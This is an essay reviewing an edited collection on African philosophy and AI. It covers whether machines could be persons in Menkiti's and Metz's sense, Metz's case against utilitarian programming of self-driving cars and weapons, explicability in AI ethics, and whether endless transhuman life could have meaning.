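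Wareham also replies that a convincing fake would be impossible to build. In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Wareham quotes Mark Bedau, a philosopher who writes on artificial life, as saying that to pass, an unthinking device would need to store more pieces of information than there are elementary particles in the universe. As a rough illustration, if a conversation could sensibly continue in ten ways at every word, there would be 10<sup>80</sup> possible conversations of eighty words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Wareham adds that moral responses would probably need even more storage, since evolution has made humans good at spotting fakes. He concludes that a machine that keeps passing our tests very probably does care.

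Language models have made this argument out of date. A model calculates each next word from numbers fixed during training instead of looking up its replies in a table, so it can answer a question that nobody has asked before. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text with a human and a machine for five minutes and then decide which was which. When the models had the same instructions to play a particular character, the judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. Llama 3.1 consists of about 405 billion numbers, which fit on an ordinary hard drive.

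Bedau's calculation rules out a giant table of answers, but that table and a mind that cares are no longer the only options. The calculation was never a good answer to Searle, because the man in his argument follows rules and doesn't look up stored conversations. It works better against Block's machine, but Block used that machine to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, not that no computer could be intelligent.

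None of this proves that language models feel nothing. Someone who agrees with Wareham could argue that a system that copes with so many new questions must understand something, and that he means behaviour that stays consistent for much longer than five minutes. But a subject in Metz's sense must also have feelings about other people's lives. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of sympathy, so we would expect them to produce sympathetic sentences whether or not they felt sympathy, and those sentences alone are poor evidence of care. Wareham would do better to look for evidence in how a system works, or in what it does when caring conflicts with its training.

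Wareham also argues, independently of the storage argument, that if machines could be persons, creating one would raise some of the same moral questions as having a child. Its makers should consider how others would receive it, and he worries about fear, envy and exclusion. He suggests that we may even need to welcome such beings to be persons in the maximal sense ourselves.

### Later arguments about machines and community

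No one seems to have replied directly to either chapter, but several writers have taken up the same question. Tjabane divides Menkiti's view of maximal personhood into four requirements and applies them to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with human-level abilities in every area. He thinks such a machine would meet only the first, which concerns its relation to a community, because engineers could program it to serve the common good. This seems too generous, because a village well also serves the common good and nobody considers it a member of the community.

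The other requirements are harder for a machine to meet. A person must be incorporated into the community through duties and rites. A machine could perform a ritual, but Tjabane doubts that it would have the free choice that morality requires, or virtues such as temperance and wit. A person must also mature morally over a lifetime, and software updates give a machine new data but not necessarily wisdom. Tjabane borrows Wareham's phrase "mere simulation" to dismiss a machine's apparent maturity, though Wareham used it to state an objection that he then tried to answer. Finally, a person must have spiritual ties to ancestors and descendants. Tjabane considers whether earlier AI systems might count as a machine's ancestors, but finds no sign of a spiritual connection between them.

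He proposes that both sides adapt. Engineers would build communitarian ethics into their machines, and philosophers would stop requiring that a person have biological origins and a spiritual link to ancestors. A machine could then become a person by, for example, preserving oral histories or even performing the circumcisions at Xhosa initiation ceremonies. African communities, like any others, are free to change their concepts. But a machine that became a person this way would have met a new standard, so Tjabane's conclusion that a machine could not meet Menkiti's standard would still hold.

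Bambale thinks less needs to change. He draws on the thought of the Hausa, one of Africa's largest cultural groups, who see *zaman lafiya*, peaceful living or harmony, as the chief goal of life. A person becomes *mutumin kirki*, a good person, by developing virtues such as patience and empathy and by building strong relationships. Bambale argues that a sufficiently advanced machine could do this too, and that the Hausa already adjust who qualifies for a title according to circumstances. For example, a *dattijo* is normally an old man respected for a long life of good relationships, but the Hausa may also use the title for an exceptional young man.

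It is a good example of flexibility about age, but the young man earns the title because he already has the qualities people expect from an elder, and nobody doubts that he is human or has feelings. Bambale would have to show that a machine could have those qualities too. He often writes as if contributing to harmony were enough, but a well-designed traffic light also contributes to harmony. When he requires empathy, he faces the simulation objection again and does not answer it. His only reference to Wareham's chapter is a footnote about Western theories.

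In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, Jecker, Atiure and Ajei use two robots from novels to separate relationships from mental abilities. Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, is a devoted companion to a sick girl. Jecker and her co-authors argue that an ethic of *ubuntu*, or humanness, gives Klara moral standing because of her relationships and kindness. Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is sentient and rational but lacks close ties. They conclude that Adam would be a person by many Western standards, including Kantian and utilitarian ones, but not in the African sense.

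This reverses the usual expectation that African accounts are harder on machines because they centre on humans. It also differs from Metz's theory, in which personhood depends on what a being is *capable* of. If Adam could form close ties but hasn't, Metz could still count him as a person, as he could a human hermit. A standard based on actual relationships is easier to check, but it seems harsh on anyone, human or machine, whom a community has shut out. *Two Steps Forward*, a reply by Jecker, Atiure and Ajei (2022) to the philosopher John-Stewart Gordon, also defends putting humans ahead of pro-social robots. On their view, even a robot as kind as Klara would have less than the equal status Wareham has in mind.

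Outside African philosophy, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes personhood depend even more on the community. It treats personhood as a status that a community confers rather than discovers. The community can also split that status into parts, so it might give an AI some of a person's obligations without the rest. Menkiti also holds that the community decides who has become a person, but he requires moral growth, which this view does not. The view offers a practical way to decide, say, who must answer for what an AI does. But if personhood is only what a community confers, it is harder to say that slave-owning societies were mistaken about who was a person, and Wareham's case for giving machines the benefit of the doubt depends on those societies having been mistaken.

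## How machines should act, and whether technology could make life meaningless

In chapter 10, Thaddeus Metz asks how engineers should program a self-driving car, a nursing robot or an automated weapon. His answer doesn't depend on whether a machine could be a person, because he treats these machines as tools. If a car fails to stop for a pedestrian, Metz thinks the car isn't culpable. He blames its maker, or more exactly whoever let it onto the street when they knew, or should have known, how it would behave.

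### Metz's case against maximizing utility

In his essay, which first appeared in Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), Metz attacks utilitarianism. He defines it as the view that an act is rational and moral only if we can expect it to produce the most good and the least bad for human beings, and perhaps animals, in the long run. Good and bad here are subjective, consisting of pleasure and pain or of satisfied and frustrated preferences.

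He explains the view's attractions fairly. Everyone's well-being counts equally, which is how most of us want officials to spend public money. People also reason this way when they choose between cycling to work, which is slow but healthy, and driving, which is quick but pollutes. The view also appeals to programmers because they can code whatever they can put a number on. A computer could estimate the pleasure and pain likely to follow from each option and pick the one with the best total. On this view, if a car must kill either one person or three, it should kill the one, even if that person is the driver.

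Metz calls this the dominant approach to programming such machines and cites nine works. These works show that researchers had proposed the approach, but not that manufacturers had adopted it. Companies now train language models on huge amounts of text, then shape their behaviour partly with human ratings and written guidelines. This process doesn't involve measuring everyone's happiness, but Metz's objections are still relevant to whoever writes the guidelines.

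Metz thinks the majority in a society can be wrong about its own values, and gives American slavery as an example. He draws on African ethics because any long-standing tradition probably has some insight to offer outsiders. So his objections ought to persuade at least some people who don't share the tradition.

Metz begins with human dignity. Many African thinkers trace it to vital force, an energy from God that people have more of than anything else we can perceive, and others trace it to a person's relationships. Metz doesn't need to choose between these accounts, because on either one nobody may treat a person merely as a means to the greater good. Kantians would agree, so this objection doesn't depend on African premises.

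Metz gives the example of a self-driving car carrying two critically injured passengers, who will die unless the car runs over a pedestrian to reach the hospital in time. He thinks this would violate the pedestrian's right to life, and most people would probably agree. But he also accepts that a car about to hit two pedestrians may swerve and hit one instead, and his account of dignity doesn't quite explain the difference. The car going to the hospital doesn't use the pedestrian as a means, because it would get there just as well if the road were empty. A better explanation may be that the swerving car will kill someone whatever it does, while the injured passengers would die of injuries they already have.

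Utilitarians have a good reply to the hospital case. Metz discusses a similar case, from Robert Nozick, about a sheriff who can stop a mob from killing two innocent people only by framing and executing a third. Utilitarians usually say that people would find out and lose trust in the courts. Metz answers by supposing that nobody finds out. That assumption is fair for one sheriff acting in secret, but a manufacturer installs the same software in thousands of cars. People would soon notice that some cars ran them over on purpose, and would stay off the streets or ban the cars. A utilitarian manufacturer would therefore build a car that never makes the calculation.

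Metz's view of machines as tools helps the utilitarian here. If the car is only a tool, we should judge the manufacturer's act, and the act with the best results may be to build a machine that follows strict rules. Metz sets aside rule-utilitarianism, the view that we should follow the rules with the best consequences, because it has had much less influence on AI. But programming a machine is very close to choosing a rule. Both sides would build much the same car, though Metz could still say, rightly it seems, that utilitarians protect the pedestrian for the wrong reason.

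Metz's next objection concerns the rights of groups. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights includes a people's right to resist domination. Suppose foreign powers enslave a small African people to mine minerals, and so many foreigners benefit that total happiness rises. Metz argues that if the enslaved people rebelled, a utilitarian weapon would fight for the slave-owners, while a just one would help the rebels no matter how many foreigners benefited.

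A utilitarian could answer that slavery is hardly ever the best option, since the foreign powers could pay the miners and get the minerals without the misery. The example also barely needs group rights, because each enslaved person already has a right not to be a slave. Metz might have done better with a case in which no individual loses anything. For example, schools might adopt an AI tutor that works best in English. Every child in a small community does well with it, but within two generations nobody speaks the community's language. If this is wrong, it wrongs the people as a whole. Metz could have built such a case on the Charter for African Cultural Renaissance, which he cites and which recognises the rights of minorities to their cultures. Many Western philosophers doubt that groups have rights of their own, so the objection from group rights relies more on African premises than the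 one about dignity does.

"Family first" is the duty to help relatives, and others one is close to, before strangers. Metz thinks a household robot should by default save its owner's mother before a visitor, whereas a utilitarian robot might save the visitor if the mother were old and sick. He also thinks a doctor's nursing robot should not abandon the doctor's long-standing patient just because another doctor's patient has slightly greater needs.

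Plenty of people outside Africa would also save their mother first. Utilitarians can accept much of this preference, because relatives usually know what each other needs and few people would buy a robot that might leave their mother in a fire. Putting family first is harder to defend for machines that serve the public. Nobody wants an ambulance dispatch system that favours the dispatcher's relatives, and Metz calls it "patently unjust" for officials to favour their families with public money. Loyal robots could also add to the advantages of people who can afford them. Metz would have to say how much greater the other patient's needs must be before the doctor's robot should go to help.

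His last objection is that utilitarians would forbid some kinds of generosity. Suppose a hungry mother and her son have one portion of food, and she would benefit from it slightly more than he would. A utilitarian would have to tell her to eat it, but Metz thinks she may give it to her son. He also thinks she may set a robot to save her child before herself in a fire. This objection draws least on African thought, as Metz takes it from two American philosophers, Nozick and Michael Slote.

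A utilitarian could reply that a mother would not enjoy the meal while her son went hungry, so real cases rarely look like this. Even in such a case, the utilitarian could call her choice a small mistake without blaming her, because the world is better with parents like her. This sounds a little cold, but an engineer only has to give her the setting. Metz's military example is less convincing. He imagines a senior officer who programs a weapons system to give his own life less weight than the lives of two soldiers, though the world would be slightly better if he survived. If other soldiers' survival depends on the officer, it isn't clear that he may make this choice for them.

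Metz notes that Kantians already accept human dignity and self-sacrifice. Only group rights and putting family first might distinguish African ethics from both of the main Western theories, and the objections based on these two ideas also need the most further work.

### Who can explain a machine's decision?

In chapter 13, the philosopher Mary Carman and the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman discuss a different demand, the principle of explicability. It comes from *AI4People* (2018), in which Luciano Floridi and colleagues compared six sets of guidelines for AI. The guidelines used words such as "transparency", "accountability" and "intelligibility", which Floridi's group combined into two questions, how the system works and who is responsible for how it works. If a bank's software refuses a market trader a loan, she should be able to find out why, and someone should be held responsible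 if the reason is bad.

*AI4People* has four other principles, taken from medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and be just. Critics in bioethics have argued that the autonomy principle neglects the communitarian values common in Africa, as Carman and Rosman explain in *Should we trust machines?*, an article for general readers. They add that very few Africans had a say in the international frameworks. Outsiders have often imposed their values on the continent, so Carman and Rosman didn't want to assume that explicability was appropriate there.

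They conclude that researchers in Africa should adopt it because it can serve African interests and values and help with technical problems in machine learning. An example from Carman and Rosman's article suggests how. Researchers have used mobile phone records to estimate how many people live in an area before and after a disaster, but vulnerable people are less likely to have phones. If aid workers know that the system counts phones, someone from the area can tell them whom it has missed. If they see only the estimate, they may send food to the wrong place.

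Some critics think that, in medicine at least, explicability adds nothing to the older four principles, which include respect for autonomy. Adams (2023) argues against them in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence in medicine*. The dispute matters for Carman and Rosman because, if explicability only served autonomy by helping patients decide for themselves, the communitarian criticism would apply to it too. But a family deciding together about a grandmother's operation needs an explanation as much as a patient deciding alone, and a community can't easily repair the harm a system has done if nobody will answer for it.

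Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on who or what makes the decision. Nobody needs to know why a phone sorted their holiday photos as it did. This is a sensible limit, and Carman and Rosman could accept it. Robbins also argues that an explanation helps only if we already know which reasons are acceptable, in which case we could write ordinary software instead of using machine learning. That goes too far, because a loan officer can see that an applicant's ethnic group is a bad reason to refuse a loan without being able to list every good one.

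Carman and Rosman end with the question of who is accountable for how a decision-making system works, which they treat as ethical rather than legal. It is hard to answer in practice because a foreign company may have built a clinic's diagnostic system with data from another continent, and a ministry may have bought it for nurses who had no say in the choice. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) proposes three principles for AI agents that diagnose patients in sub-Saharan Africa, as hypotheses without new data. The paper calls for studies of whether patients know when an agent is making decisions about them, and whether staff in poorly equipped clinics could realistically override it. A rule that a human must be able to overrule the machine does little for a patient if there is no doctor to check the diagnosis.

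An explanation also has to make sense to the person who gets it. According to an article from the Carnegie Endowment, a credit-scoring system's explanations may be irrelevant or incomprehensible where people mostly use cash. A trader who has repaid her neighbours for twenty years would learn little from being told that she has no credit history. Participants in *Lost in Translation* (2026) wanted explanations in local languages that referred to everyday experience. Under Carman and Rosman's principle, systems should be intelligible, and these examples suggest that engineers need to ask the people who use a system whether it is.

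Scholars have meanwhile become more suspicious of the global frameworks. According to the review *Whose responsibility?* (2026), many complain that the frameworks present transparency and accountability as universal values, when these often come from Western liberalism. They want more attention given to African values, such as ubuntu and *ujamaa*, a socialist idea of cooperative economics. These scholars may be right about where the principles came from, but Carman and Rosman have a good answer, because they defended the principle by what it could do for people in Africa and did not assume it was universal.

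### African values and the companies that build AI

Samuel Segun, one of the collection's editors, has since argued more broadly, in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?* (2024), that the pursuit of profit through AI threatens both Afro-communitarianism and human dignity. He compares technology companies to colonial powers because they take data from Africa without informed consent and pay workers poorly to label it. Some of these workers label images used to train self-driving cars.

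Most of this would be wrong on almost any ethical theory, and a mining company could do much the same without AI. But Segun draws attention to how a machine's makers treat people, which Metz leaves out. Metz asks how a machine should treat the people it encounters, so a car could meet his standards on the road even if its makers had exploited the people who labelled its data.

Segun also uses Metz's theory of moral status to suggest that care robots and robot nannies could join the moral community, since people identify with them and show them solidarity. He thinks self-driving cars and autonomous weapons probably could not. He adds that questions about consciousness do not apply here, which is hard to reconcile with Metz's requirement that people be able to harm or benefit a member of the moral community.

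The philosopher Fainos Mangena is more concerned with the advice that AI gives. In an essay in *Aeon*, reported by De Mauro (2026) in *Colonialismo*, a column in the Italian magazine *Internazionale*, Mangena imagines someone in Harare, the capital of Zimbabwe, who asks an AI how to live. Its answers partly reflect the values of its Western makers, and over time the user may start to act on values he doesn't share. Mangena also says that AI supports only 42 of the more than two thousand languages spoken in Africa, or about 2%. It must exclude far fewer than 98% of Africans, because many speak several languages and some of the 42 probably have millions of speakers. But someone who speaks only an unsupported language cannot use it at all.

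Mangena's worry about values is reasonable, but it is not obvious what a better AI would do. Suppose the user has a job offer abroad and his parents are getting old. An AI that considers only his career would overlook his parents, whom many Zimbabweans would think of first. An AI that tells him to stay because he is African would be worse, particularly if he wants to leave because his family mistreats him. The AI should probably ask about his parents and let him say how much they matter to the decision. Metz's point about slavery also applies here, since the most common values in a place can be mistaken.

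Appeals to ubuntu often don't address specific cases like this. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) criticises writers who praise ubuntu for promoting care and solidarity without showing how it would change an ethical analysis or the way institutions work. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Metz, because he says which person the robot should save.

### Could an endless life have meaning?

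Chapters 8 and 9 are about how technology might change human beings. In chapter 8, Ojochogwu Abdul argues that transhumanism and the singularity bear on life's meaning at three levels: the individual, the species and the cosmos. A person might have centuries to finish their projects, for example, and conscious life might spread across the galaxy, as some transhumanists hope. Abdul's perspective is Afrofuturist, meaning that he imagines the future through African history and thought. He reworks African ideas while engaging with other traditions, so that Africans can have their own account of a transhuman future.

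It is a good reason to write about the future, but the claim that a larger life would be more meaningful needs an argument. Someone who finds life pointless may still find it pointless after living ten times as long. Abdul's position therefore depends heavily on the account of meaning he starts from.

Attoe and his co-author, who is probably Amara Esther Chimakonam, compare three such accounts in chapter 9. The first is that a life has meaning if it fulfils a purpose given by God. The second ties meaning to vital force. The third, which they call the communal normative function theory, is that people live meaningfully when they strive for the highest level of personhood by promoting harmony and the common good. They choose the communal theory as the best suited to people who had used technology to live forever.

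If God's purpose for us includes dying and joining the ancestors, an immortal would never complete it. Vital force comes from God, and a treatment that keeps the body alive may have no effect on it. But an immortal could still look after their neighbours. The communal theory also fits Attoe's earlier view that the mind is only brain activity, because it doesn't require a soul or a spiritual energy.

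The theory offers a reply to the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued in 1973 that an endless life would become unbearably dull once we had exhausted the things we care about. Someone who lives for other people may take much longer to reach that point, because those people keep changing and needing new things.

But immortality would change the community too. If technology also ended disease and poverty, people would need less help. If nobody died, there might be little room for children, and bringing them up is one of the main ways people contribute to a community. Respect for elders would also mean something different if they were six hundred years old and never stepped aside, so that people of fifty still weren't taken seriously. The authors also have to say what an immortal would do after reaching the highest level of personhood. They could answer that people have to keep earning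 it, which seems true in ordinary lives as well.

Technology that can improve people's characters raises another problem, though Ademola Fayemi welcomes the possibility. His *Personhood in a transhumanist context* (2018) defends an Afrofuturist account of personhood that accepts some parts of transhumanism and rejects others. According to Chimakonam, Fayemi starts from the Yoruba idea of the *inú*, a psychological self that shapes character and that divination can alter. If divination may alter it, Fayemi sees no reason why technology may not. Moral enhancement could make a sadist friendly, and genetic engineering might cure political corruption by changing the genes behind it.

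Enhancement is not a very plausible cure for corruption. Whether officials take bribes depends a great deal on what they earn and how likely they are to be caught, and the same person may behave differently in a different job. Chimakonam grants that enhancement would work and serve the common good, but argues that it would still be incompatible with Afro-communitarian personhood. For Menkiti, personhood is something people achieve and can fail to achieve. If engineers built it into people, they could not fail, so it would no longer be an achievement.

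Her argument works best against perfect enhancement. A drug that made someone less quick to anger would still leave plenty of room for failure, and we don't think less of people's kindness because they were born with a calm temper. Fayemi could also ask whether the victims of corruption should have to put up with it so that officials can earn their virtue, since most victims would probably prefer honest officials, whatever made them honest.

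If Chimakonam did co-write chapter 9, her two arguments together imply that an immortal can find meaning in striving for personhood only if it is still possible to fail. The communal theory could therefore give meaning to a life that technology had made endless, but not to one that it had also made morally flawless.

Chimakonam (2024) extends her work to machines in *The ethics at the intersection of artificial intelligence and transhumanism*. She considers AI with a human capacity for moral judgement alongside people with enhanced morals, and proposes principles for research and policy based on Afro-communitarian personhood. Her earlier objection to Fayemi seems to apply to both the machines and the people. Engineers have good reason to want a machine that cannot do wrong, but on Menkiti's account such a machine could not achieve personhood either.
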